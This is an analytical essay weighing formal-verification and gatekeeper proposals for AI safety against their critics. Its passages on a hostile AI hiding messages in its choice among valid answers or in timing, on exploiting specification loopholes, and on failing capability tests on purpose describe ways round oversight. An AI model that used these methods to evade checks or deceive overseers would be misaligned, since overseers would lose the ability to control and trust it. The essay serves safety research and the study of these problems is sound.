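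This is why he objects that a world model and a specification only move the problem. Moving it can still be progress if the new problem is easier. For the tank, "Will it ever overflow?" becomes "Can water get in other than through the valve?" Someone can inspect the tank, see that it has no lid, and buy one. But if an AI proposes experiments for a biology laboratory, "Is this experiment safe?" becomes "Does this model include every way the experiment could hurt anyone?", and a biologist might find the original question easier.

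One participant in the online discussion was more hopeful, saying that formal proofs move the conversation to whether the proof is correct and whether it proves the right thing, and that both are steps in the right direction. The critics also need models, since anyone who lists the ways a laboratory could cause harm is using a model of the laboratory, even if only a mental one.

### Safety belongs to the whole system

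In his comments on Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, Hatfield-Dodds also wrote that "safety is a system property" and that the system includes its social and technical surroundings. He recommended the opening chapters of *Engineering a Safer World*, by the engineer Nancy Leveson. On this view, nobody can prove that a component is safe by itself, because whether it causes harm depends on what people connect it to and how they use it.

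The tank example shows how this can happen even when every proof is correct. Two tanks must each stay at level 2 or higher, and each can lose up to 1 unit per step. An engineer can prove that a water main delivering 1 unit per step is enough to keep either tank safe. But if both tanks share that main, and both are at 2 and lose a full unit, the main can refill only one of them, and the other drops to 1. Each proof relied on the assumption that its tank would receive the water it needed.

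An engineer can fix this by modelling both tanks and the main together. Dalrymple and colleagues propose more or less this, since their world model is supposed to cover every effect that matters to the specification. But the model has to keep expanding, because the operators may get tired of the gatekeeper's refusals and run a hose around the valve, or the owner may cut the maintenance budget. A model can allow for all of this, but the more human actions it allows for, the less a verifier can prove.

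Hatfield-Dodds challenged readers to write a world model and a safety specification for a biology lab that would block unsafe outcomes without blocking Kevin Esvelt's research. Esvelt works on gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through wild populations, and on preventing engineered pandemics. Whether an experiment in this area is dangerous can depend on who learns the result, what they intend to do with it and what defences exist elsewhere, none of which can be observed in the experiment itself. A proof could still usefully show that a freezer stays locked without the right credentials, but it would not show whether the research is safe.

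### What the critics would do instead

None of these critics wants to abolish formal verification. Hatfield-Dodds says he quite likes it, and he strongly supports the research as part of a varied portfolio. He did not co-author the 2024 paper because he thought it too enthusiastic about verification and too dismissive of other methods. He agrees that developers should have to reach high levels of assurance before they deploy, or even develop, an AI that could cause a catastrophe. He would seek that assurance through threat modelling (listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen), and through experiments and verification wherever each works. He also bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody would soon produce a provably unpickable mechanical lock.

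Dickson would keep verifying code, especially as AI systems take over power plants and water treatment. He says people must look beyond formal verification to address the gravest threats, but he names no alternative in his conclusion.

De Millo and colleagues wanted programmers to aim for reliability instead of perfection, as other engineers do. Programmers would reuse general designs that many people had examined, and improve their understanding by successive approximation. One of their examples was SYNCHEM, a program for synthesising organic chemicals. Its developers could judge it by whether it synthesised the chemical, and improve it if it didn't.

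That is good advice when people can see a failure and survive it. It is much less reassuring when an AI might hide its failures or cause one that nobody could recover from. People can model threats without waiting for a disaster, but they cover only the threats they think of, and Tegmark and Omohundro's argument is about an adversary who thinks of more. Hatfield-Dodds doesn't claim that his methods would guarantee safety against such an adversary. He and Ammann disagree mainly about how much of the effort verification deserves.

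## Whether large AI systems can be verified at all

How much effort verification deserves depends partly on whether it can work for large AI systems at all. Some critics say that mathematical logic makes it impossible. Others say only that modern neural networks are much too big to verify. The argument from logic is the weaker of the two, although it sounds more decisive.

### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. One could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D stops, and stops if H predicts that D runs forever. H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist.

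Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, covers any property that some programs have and others don't, provided it depends only on a program's behaviour and not on how its code is written. The theorem states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever take a particular unsafe action, such as opening the valve of a tank. Suppose such a checker existed. To find out whether some program Q stops, someone could give the checker a new program that first runs Q in a simulation with no access to the valve, and then opens the valve. The new program opens the valve exactly when Q stops, so the checker's answer would reveal whether Q stops. Turing proved that no program can do that for every Q.

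Alfonseca and colleagues applied this to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk summarise the argument in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A superintelligence ought to be general enough to run any program, so ensuring that it is safe would require ensuring that arbitrary programs are safe, which is impossible. Many press reports took the argument to mean that nobody can design a complex AI without unintended consequences.

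CSER replies that engineers don't need to judge arbitrary programs, only the ones they intend to run. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply, so they assume that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as part of its operation. CSER answers that designers could build a superintelligence that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

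That answer was easier to give in 2021 than it is now, when AI agents write and run new programs all the time. But the proposals don't depend on it. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always gives an answer and is both sound and complete, but a gatekeeper only needs to be sound. If it refuses a safe program that arrives without a proof, the AI has to find another way to do the job. For example, if a program repeats a step "until the search succeeds", it could be very hard to find out whether it ever stops. The AI could instead write one that repeats the step at most 100 times, which obviously stops if the step does. People who write software for verification already use limits like this wherever they can.

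A neural network produces an output by carrying out a fixed list of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so it always stops. Undecidability is therefore not the main problem in verifying one.

### Two newer impossibility results

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI all at once. The result depends heavily on how they define these words:

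- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an AGI if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

Their proof adapts Turing's halting-problem argument. In the simplest version, a system A judges whether programs always stop. The proof constructs a program that runs A on the program's own code. If A answers that the program always stops, the program loops forever. Otherwise, it stops at once. A safe system can't answer that this program stops, because that answer would make itself false. The program therefore stops. A human who assumes that A is safe can prove this, but A can't give the answer, so A is not an AGI.

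The theorem is correct, but it is a weak objection to proof-based safety. A gatekeeper would reject the program used in the proof, and nothing useful would be lost. A second AI that trusted A could give the right answer. The same problem can arise for humans. Suppose a program could consult a mathematician, Alice, and looped forever if she said it stopped. Alice could not correctly say that it stops, although her colleagues could see that it does. Under the theorem's definition of AGI, one such failure is enough to disqualify a system. Its definition of safety is also far from the usual one, since an AI that gave accurate instructions for making nerve gas would count as safe. Panigrahy and Sharan say that real systems could rely on more practical definitions. They also distinguish their theorem from the older claim by Lucas and Penrose that human mathematicians can do what no machine can.

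Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, makes a claim about the limits of verification that would matter more if it were true. The Kolmogorov complexity of a bit string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million. Hasan encodes each action of an AI as a string containing the input, the output and the policy the output must obey. He assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least a fixed positive fraction of strings comply with their policy, so there are compliant strings of arbitrarily high complexity.

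He then proves that, once n is large enough, a sound verifier can't prove any statement of the form "x complies, and its complexity is more than n". Suppose it could for n equal to a billion. A program could search through all possible proofs until it found one of such a statement, and then print that x. The program might be a million bits long, which contradicts the proven statement that printing x takes more than a billion bits.

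Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant actions above any given level of complexity, but this doesn't follow. His theorem concerns the statement that an action x complies and that its complexity exceeds a given level. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that the part about complexity can't be proved. A verifier has to prove only that x complies. Suppose that x contains a long record of random sensor noise, followed by a tank's level and a proposed inflow, and that the policy requires these last two numbers to add up to at most 10. The noise can make x arbitrarily complex, but the verifier only has to add the two numbers and check the total.

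Hasan recommends that each action carry its own proof, which is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro want. But his definition already lets a verifier use any valid proof, so if his conclusion were right, attaching the proof to the action wouldn't help.

### Bounds that grow

The argument from size is much harder to answer. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that even a very small model, with only a few billion parameters, is far larger than anything that verification tools can usefully handle. (The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts.)

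A typical claim about a neural network is that its output stays within an allowed range whenever its inputs stay within certain ranges. The simplest way to prove this is to carry a lower and an upper limit through every step of the calculation. If a is between 0 and 1 and b is between 2 and 5, then a + b is between 2 and 6. These interval bounds are sound, meaning the true value can never fall outside them. Computing them takes only about twice as much work as running the network.

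The weakness of interval arithmetic is that it ignores how quantities are related. In the online discussion of the proposal he wrote with Tegmark, Omohundro gives the example of x − x, where x is between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies of x as if they could differ, so it returns a range from −1 (0 − 1) to 1 (1 − 0).

In a deep network this error can compound. For example, a layer might take two numbers, u and v, and return (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. Applying it twice gives back u and v, so a stack of 20 such layers returns its inputs unchanged. If the stack's inputs are both between −1 and 1, so are its outputs.

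Interval bounds give a very different answer. After one layer, each number can be as large as 2/√2, or about 1.41, but they can't both be 1.41 at once, because u would have to be 2. Interval bounds lose this information, so the second layer starts from a square that includes impossible combinations, and the limits grow by another factor of √2. They double every two layers, reaching ±1,024 after 20 layers and over a million after 40. If the safety requirement is that the first output never exceeds 2, the network meets it easily, but the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but far too loose to prove the requirement is met.

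### Splitting the problem

The standard remedy is branch-and-bound. A verifier splits the range of inputs into smaller pieces, calculates bounds for each, and splits again wherever the bounds are still too loose. For x − x, where x is between 0 and 1, splitting the range in half reduces the bounds to ±0.5, and splitting it into a hundred equal pieces reduces them to ±0.01.

The computation required rises quickly. A verifier that used equal squares would need about 1,000 divisions along each of the two inputs, or about a million squares, to prove that the 20-layer stack never exceeds 2. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and even cutting each input's range in half would give more than 10⁹²⁴ pieces.

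Better tools keep track of the relationships between numbers. A tool that writes every intermediate result as a formula in u and v finds that the 20 layers cancel out. But real networks contain nonlinear steps, most commonly the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the input could have either sign, no single linear formula describes the output, and the tool has to enclose it between two straight lines. For inputs between −1 and 1, the upper line allows an output of 0.5 when the input is 0, although the true output is 0.

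A verifier can remove this slack by treating positive and negative inputs to each ReLU separately, since the ReLU is linear in each case. But 50 such ReLUs have about 10¹⁵ combinations of cases, and 300 have about 10⁹⁰. Good tools work only because they rule out most combinations in large groups.

Researchers don't expect to find a verification method that is always fast. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, who belong to the team behind the best existing verifier, describe the problem as "NP-complete and slow" in *Clip-and-Verify*. NP-complete problems are a large family for which nobody has found a fast general method, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all. One example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of clauses such as "a or b or not c".

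One can turn any 3-SAT puzzle into a question about a ReLU network, using 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "a or b or not c", a ReLU applied to c − a − b gives 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these results for all the clauses, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. A second output is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, which rules out answers such as "half true". A verifier that could always quickly find an input that makes the first output 1 and the second 0, or prove that none exists, could quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

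Like Rice's theorem, this result is about the worst case. It doesn't show that verification will be hard for a network trained to make it easy. Experiments are needed to find out how hard real networks are to verify.

### What verifiers could handle by 2026

Developers of these tools have held a competition every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or about 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Some of its results were:

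| What the networks do | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a controlled system within safe limits | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predict when aircraft parts will wear out | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Generate a picture of a car at a given distance | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
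| Classify small pictures into 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The number of inputs seems to matter at least as much as the number of parameters. The comparison is imperfect, though, because whoever proposes a set of problems decides how hard they are. For the image classifiers, the proposers removed the cases that a basic method could already prove.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, as the largest network in the competition. VGG-16 was also the largest the year before, and the competition has used it since 2022. Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, about 3,000 times as many. Language models are also transformers, a type of network that is harder to verify. The two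 transformers in the competition's image-recognition problems had at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers made them shallow and narrow so that tools would have a chance of verifying them, and they identify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly.

More computation would raise these limits. Each tool ran on one rented machine, usually with a single graphics chip, and most sets of problems had a total time limit of about six hours. A large laboratory could use millions of times as much computation. But where the number of cases doubles with every unstable ReLU, a million times the computation allows for only about 20 more unstable ReLUs.

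The tools also prove only modest properties. For image classifiers, the usual one is local robustness, which means that the network gives one particular picture the same label as long as no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. A proof of this covers far more altered pictures than anyone could test, but it doesn't apply to a new photograph. A similar limitation affects a set of problems about language, in which a small network must recognise when a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The proof covers a box of such lists around some known rewordings, but not the language model itself or new wordings that fall outside the box.

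Some networks are easier to verify because people trained them to be. In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, the best-performing training methods produced a network that correctly classified 84 per cent of ordinary pictures. α,β-CROWN could prove that the network would still classify 66 per cent of the pictures correctly if each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, changed by up to 2. For changes of up to 8, a similar network correctly classified only 57 per cent of ordinary pictures, and the tool could prove robustness for 35 per cent. Even for networks trained in this way, 2,994 of 60,000 verification attempts were unfinished after 1,000 seconds. Verifiability therefore depends partly on how designers choose to train a network, but so far the networks trained for it have been less accurate.

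The verifiers themselves make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples from 8 of the 13 tools, ranging from one case for α,β-CROWN to 955 for a tool with a last-minute bug. Vibecheck, the runner-up, had none, although its developers had an AI write it over two months. When a tool reports that a property holds, people usually have to trust it. The organisers would eventually like every such answer to come with a proof certificate.

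### Rounding and unpredictable hardware

Most verification tools calculate with exact numbers, but computers round most numbers to fit a format with limited precision, called floating point. The order of a calculation can therefore change its result. In the common 64-bit format, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds back to 10¹⁶, so (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Graphics chips may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, so the same model can give different outputs for the same input.

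Hatfield-Dodds says that if a proof treats floating-point numbers as real numbers, its conclusions will be "completely irrelevant". That goes too far for a property that holds by a wide margin, because rounding errors are too small to change the result. But rounding can matter when the result is close to the limit. In earlier verification competitions, the judges accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the stated limits, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another submitted an acceptable counterexample to it. The 2026 rules are stricter, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that in the closest cases the answer still depends on which software and hardware run the network.

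Omohundro doesn't think rounding is a serious obstacle. He says the number formats are precisely defined, and a proof needs only a range that is certain to contain the result, even if the chip's behavior is unpredictable. Another participant in the same discussion replied that for a real model such as Llama, those ranges would grow so wide that they would prove nothing.

The example with the cancelling layers shows how both can be right. Suppose there are 100 layers instead of 20, and rounding changes each number by at most one ten-millionth at each layer. These layers only rotate or reflect an error and never make it longer, so the total error in either output is at most about 0.000014. Interval bounds would put it at up to 270 million. A useful bound exists, as Omohundro says, but finding it requires knowing something about what the layers do.

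The other participant concluded that people will have to assume that rounding errors are random and that no adversary controls them. He thinks the assumption is reasonable, but he also thinks an adversary who could choose the order of the additions could push an AI into dangerous behaviour. The assumption therefore belongs in the trusted base, along with the chip that is supposed to satisfy it.

### Understanding the network first

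Someone who notices that the layers cancel in pairs can prove in one line what brute force would need a million squares to prove. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this with trained networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a network has learned, to find how small transformers picked the largest of a few numbers. They then used that knowledge to prove lower limits on how often the transformers were right.

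"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" compared many proofs of different lengths about a network's accuracy. A proof that tries every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest to check. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and among proofs of similar length, a more accurate understanding gave a tighter bound. This is encouraging because it suggests that the computation a proof requires depends on how well people understand the network as well as on its size. It also gives interpretability researchers an objective test of their explanations, since a mistaken one won't produce a good bound.

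But their transformers were tiny and the task was trivial, and they still ran into a problem they expect to get worse in larger models. A trained network carries out its algorithm only approximately, and the errors have no pattern that a short proof could use, so the proof has to allow for the worst case. Suppose a network adds up 10,000 numbers, each of which is off by up to 0.001. The total could be off by as much as 10 if all the errors point the same way, but it will usually be off by 0.1 or less if they are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

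Heuristic arguments are an attempt to use the second figure instead of the first. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposed looking for a systematic way to estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are unrelated unless someone points out a relationship. Mathematicians often reason this way about prime numbers, and are usually right. For the sum above, the method would estimate an error of about 0.1, and anyone who found that many of the errors were linked could submit that as a correction.

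A heuristic argument might scale to large networks, and it could give estimates for events too rare to turn up in tests. But it is much weaker than a proof, which stays valid whatever anyone discovers later. A heuristic estimate can change with the next correction, and nothing limits the size of the change. This matters most when there is an adversary, because someone who hides a backdoor in a network has added exactly the kind of relationship that the estimate assumes is absent.

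### Leaving the weights alone

Omohundro has largely conceded the point about size. He defends the use of bounds in the discussion with his critics, but writes that trying to bound the behaviour of complex networks such as transformers may not be fruitful. He doesn't think he needs to bound them, because the proof would be about a program, a control policy or a simple network that the large AI produces for the job. If the AI can't supply one of these with a proof, he says, it "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". Ammann's version doesn't depend on verifying frontier models either, because she doesn't intend it for chatbots.

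The argument from size refutes the hope that someone could take a frontier model as it is and prove that it will never do anything harmful, but it doesn't refute the less ambitious proposals that proponents of proof-based safety are making.

The "simple network" that Omohundro mentions would still need verifying, and the competition results support him here. The smallest controllers in the table come with a description of how the system they control behaves. These systems have between two and six variables. The verifier must show that the controller respects the safety limits and that no step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one, as in the proof for the tank. α,β-CROWN proved this for 6 of the 12, covering every state within the given bounds, and for the other 6 it found a state where the property fails.

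## Checking what an AI proposes instead of the AI itself

The main reply to the argument from size is that a large AI can design a small controller without ever operating the machine itself, so the verifier only has to handle the controller. Dalrymple and colleagues don't require the AI to be interpretable or developed in a particular way, because their guarantee can apply to its output.

### From a proposal to an action

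Suppose a water company wants a control program for the tank with the long pipe, where water ordered in one step arrives in the next. With a gatekeeper, the work would go like this:

1. Engineers write the model of the tank, pipe and drain, and the specification that the level never exceeds 10. An AI may help, but people have to read and approve both.
2. The AI, which has no connection to the valve, writes a control program and a proof that a tank run by this program meets the specification in the model.
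3. A small checker goes through the proof line by line. It also confirms that the proof is about this program, this model and this specification, since a valid proof of something else would be useless.
4. If everything checks, the gatekeeper installs the program. If not, nothing changes, and the AI can try again.

The gatekeeper can instead check every action at the valve, as it did for the first tank. This takes more checking, but it lets the company use skills that nobody knows how to turn into a program.

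Older proposals for "boxing" a dangerous AI limit the channels through which it can affect the world, for example by letting it only answer questions. Dalrymple and colleagues say their gatekeeper differs because it verifies what comes through the channel. A boxed AI could give its operators a pump design with a hidden flaw, and they might build it. A gatekeeper would refuse the design if the specification rules out that kind of flaw. The proof checker has to read files that a possible adversary wrote, and a bug in it could let a false proof through, which is a good reason to keep the checker to a few hundred lines.

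A proof can also take the form of a conversation. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) studies models that answer a question and then respond to a verifier's queries until it accepts or rejects the answer. For any question, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, even if the model has unlimited computing power and a full description of how the verifier works. The model has to do well only on average. If it convinces the verifier on at least a fraction β of typical questions, at least a fraction β − s of its answers are correct. If β is 0.9 and s is one in a million, the user may have to do without an answer a tenth of the time, but the verifier will almost never accept a wrong one.

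Amit and colleagues tested this only on simple arithmetic, and their theorems cover questions with exactly one right answer. Whether a plan is safe can be proved only relative to a model of the world, which algebra problems don't require. Amit and colleagues also propose training a model by rewarding it whenever the verifier accepts, an approach that other researchers have since applied to full-scale language models. If the verifier's specification has a loophole, this training will reward the model for finding it.

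### A backup plan that is always ready

A program that runs a machine for years needs a proof that covers all those years. Control engineers can avoid much of this work with the Simplex architecture, which combines a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches to the backup while it can still prevent a failure. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground and uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre as its backup. Some engineers want the backup, the monitor and the switch verified very thoroughly, while others think the design shouldn't have to assume that the backup is safe.

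Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show how to do without a verified backup. At every time step:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller extends it into a plan that starts with that command and is meant to end somewhere safe.
3. A decision module checks whether the plan would keep the machine safe for ever, whatever disturbances the model allows. If so, the module stores the plan in place of the old one. If not, or if the check takes too long, it keeps the old plan.
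4. The machine carries out the next command in the stored plan.

The proof of safety also uses induction. The machine starts with a safe plan stored, and only another safe plan can replace it, so the machine always has a safe plan to follow. It stays safe even if both controllers are wrong, as long as the decision module is correct.

For the tank with the pipe, the backup plan is to shut the valve and leave it shut. Suppose the level is 7, the pipe holds 3 units, and the AI proposes another 3. The decision module calculates that if the drain were blocked, the level would be 10 after one step and 13 after two, so it rejects the proposal and the valve stays shut. The earlier proof depended on somebody noticing that the level and the water in the pipe have to be added together. The module makes this unnecessary by following the water for two steps, after which the pipe is empty.

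Ammann uses this design to argue that proofs over short periods can be enough. In her summary, the gatekeeper only has to show that the backup could still rescue the system, which may mean looking just two steps ahead. But she leaves out Mehmood and colleagues' explicit condition that every accepted plan must end in a state that stays safe for ever. A car could meet this condition by parking at the side of the road, and a drone by landing.

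The tank that feeds the sprinklers has no such resting state, because its level must stay between 2 and 10. In the simplest version of the design, the last command of a plan repeats indefinitely. If that command lets any water in, a blocked drain will eventually make the tank overflow. If it lets none in, a working drain will eventually take the level below 2. The plan would have to end with a rule that responds to the level, and someone would have to prove that rule safe. Checks can be short only if the machine can safely stop or somebody has already proved that it stays safe in the long term.

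Mehmood and colleagues tried their design on simulated F-16s flying towards the same point. Their backup used neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. The decision module, which required 1,500 feet, kept the three at least 1,602 feet apart, and it kept 15 aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart. It also interfered less in a case with four aircraft, letting them fly much closer to their direct routes, while the networks alone forced detours that kept them 5,342 feet apart.

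That half-foot margin means little outside the simulation, because the module checked each plan by running the aircraft model forward, which gives the right answer only if nothing disturbs the aircraft. If the model allows for gusts or faulty sensors, the module has to calculate every state that could result. Mehmood and colleagues made this calculation in about two milliseconds for seven robots with very simple motion, but they described such calculations as intractable for large nonlinear systems.

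Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for AI in general. People could approve an AI for a fixed period, after which the system would shut down or go into a safe mode unless it passed verification again. Shorter periods are easier to verify but require more frequent verification. But verification can miss harm that appears after the period ends. A plan for a chemical plant might be safe on every day of the month it covers and still cause corrosion that bursts a pipe a year later. No backup can undo some actions, such as publishing a document or releasing an organism into the wild. The gatekeeper has to refuse such actions unless it has a proof that covers all their consequences.

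### What a choice can reveal

Suppose 1,024 different designs would pass the check. By choosing which one to propose, an AI can send a 10-bit message to anyone who knows which message each design stands for, even though the design is good. In general, a choice among N valid answers can carry up to log₂ N bits. A long program may contain hundreds of choices that don't affect what it does, such as variable names, so it could carry hundreds of bits. This matters if people are using a gatekeeper because they think the AI might manipulate anyone it communicates with.

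Ammann's reply is to require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* pointed out that people would also have to limit how often they used the system. A thousand uses could convey a thousand bits, or about 125 characters of ordinary text.

A unique answer can usually be proved in more than one way. The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. To prove it, an AI can point out that 6 divides both numbers and that 3 × 30 − 84 = 6, so anything that divides both must also divide 6. It could also use 4 × 84 − 11 × 30 = 6, or any of infinitely many other such combinations. The gatekeeper would therefore have to delete the proof after checking it and pass on only the answer. Deleting the proof conflicts with another aim of guaranteed safe AI,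 because Dalrymple and colleagues give their highest grade to proofs that people can read.

Uniqueness is also hard to specify and prove. Most engineering problems have many good solutions, so the specification would have to define which one is best and how to break ties. Proving that a delivery route with 20 stops takes less than eight hours only requires adding up the times, but proving that no other route is faster requires ruling out about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ other orders. Clever methods can rule out most of them in large groups, but the proof is still much harder to find. Ammann allows for a compromise in which people accept several possible answers but limit how much information the choice can carry. For example, a tool that rewrote every program in one standard form would remove many of the meaningless choices.

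None of this covers information that leaks in other ways, such as through how long the AI takes to answer a question or how much energy it uses, as the same commenter noted. The commenter also admitted that nobody knows how many bits from a hostile AI are safe, and suspected that 1,000 bits in a minute would be more dangerous than 1,000 bits in a year. A limit on hidden messages also doesn't limit the effects of the answer itself. Another critic observed that a system free to help its users in ways they hadn't considered is probably also free to harm them in such ways.

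### Who would pay for a gatekeeper

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that explicit software won't outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. He is happy to use explicit software where it performs better, but says people will keep using machine learning for everything else, and something other than explicit software has to make that safe.

Omohundro replies that nobody has to give up machine learning, because a gatekeeper can check the actions of a system that contains neural networks. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where people can specify what it means to avoid collisions even though nobody can specify what it means to recognise objects correctly. This is a fair answer to the specification problem, but the gatekeeper still needs data on where the pedestrians are, and that would probably come from a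 neural network whose correct behaviour nobody can specify.

Gatekeepers cost money even when they work. Somebody has to write the model and the specification, the checks take time, and a cautious gatekeeper will refuse some profitable actions that would have been safe. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that these costs give developers a reason to cut corners, but they count on reusing specifications and tools to lower them. Reuse should work well for a thousand similar water tanks, but less well for an AI whose job changes every day.

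If gatekeepers remain expensive, a company that uses them will lose business to one that doesn't, unless the law requires both to use them. Dalrymple and colleagues want something like this for the riskiest systems, but a national law doesn't bind foreign competitors. Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber make the same point against a pause in AI development, in the document that began the online discussion of Omohundro's proposal with Tegmark. They say that China or other countries could speed up while the United States paused, and that anyone can release a powerful model on the internet. Both points count equally against a law that requires gatekeepers.

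One participant in that discussion couldn't see how the approach could be an alternative to pausing AI when its early goals were so modest. Omohundro answered that a pause would be great if it were possible, and that he had signed the open letter calling for one. But he thought it would give people only a little time, which they would need to use to build provably safe systems.

His better answer, like Dougherty's, is to protect targets such as power grids and banks with verified software, which helps wherever the attacking AI is running. The owners of a power grid can start on this without any agreement between AI developers. Goldhaber and Omohundro expect little demand for it until an AI-powered attack has done serious harm, so they want plans ready by then. Omohundro also wants proof-checking chips, but these would depend entirely on coordination, because a single large chipmaker outside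 the scheme could supply everyone who wanted to avoid it.

### A loop around a tool

Some supporters of proof-based safety want "tool AI", which solves the problems people give it but has no goals of its own. Hatfield-Dodds calls this proposal unstable because somebody will ask the tool what a robot should do next and have it write the answer as robot commands. A short program can then run the commands, report the results to the tool and ask again. He says this "trivial for-loop" is the only difference between a tool and an agent.

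Omohundro replies that people don't need AI agents that can take arbitrary actions in pursuit of their own goals. He thinks an AI that accepts only formal problem statements and returns only solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved just as well. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer Hatfield-Dodds, whose objection is about what somebody will do, not what people need. Omohundro seems to recognise this difficulty. He says the problem would be simpler if powerful AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, which governments could regulate, but he fears that models small enough to run on a phone may soon be able to cause harm.

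Safety depends heavily on where the gatekeeper is. The AI that fills the first tank is already an agent in a loop, but the safety proof still holds because every command has to pass the gatekeeper at the valve. If the gatekeeper were on the developer's server instead, someone who stole the model could run it without the gatekeeper.

Omohundro would put a gatekeeper between the AI and any machine that synthesises DNA, and let it pass only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. Repeated requests would not get an agent any other sequence. This doesn't require control over anybody's AI. It does require every manufacturer to build the check into its machines and older machines to go out of use, so it too depends on regulation. But there are far fewer makers of DNA synthesisers than people who can write a loop that turns a model into an agent. The method has no obvious equivalent for an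 AI that does harm by talking to people, because there is no machine between them in which to install a check.

### What the method is for

Ammann accepts much of this, and limits guaranteed safe AI to certain jobs and to systems that could greatly increase someone's ability to cause large-scale harm. These systems might be able to exploit the psychology of anyone who talks to them, copy themselves out of their developer's control, or improve themselves through their own research. She compares her approach to AI control, a research programme that also tries to get useful work out of a powerful AI without trusting it.

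Her upper limit, AI that could discover new physics, makes sense because a proof that assumes known physics may not hold for a device that uses unknown physics. But finding out whether an AI has this ability presumably requires testing it, and an AI that wanted to hide the ability might fail on purpose. Supporters of proofs give this as a reason not to rely on tests, yet they would need such a test to know whether their own method applied.

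Ammann thinks the method suits research and development processes as well as electrical grids and supply chains, but not systems whose behaviour is chaotic. It can still suit systems that involve people, because their behaviour can average out. If each of a million households has a 1 per cent chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute, and they decide independently, the number of kettles will nearly always be within 300 of 10,000. That no longer holds if they are all watching the same football match and it has just reached half-time. She excludes problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She also excludes chatbots, because she thinks natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what is safe.

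The 2024 paper that Ammann co-wrote covers a wider range of uses. Its examples of guaranteed safe AI include household robots that help people with special needs and an agent that diagnoses patients and recommends treatment, both of which depend heavily on particular individuals. Its other examples, such as translating code between programming languages and allocating computing power in a data centre, fit her limits much better.

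A commenter on Ammann's post asked what share of economically valuable work would be left if people used such AIs only for tasks where they could verify that an answer was both correct and unique. Ammann gives no figure in the post, but she says that more fields are suitable than one might think, and that people could use the same process to produce many applications, though each would be narrow.

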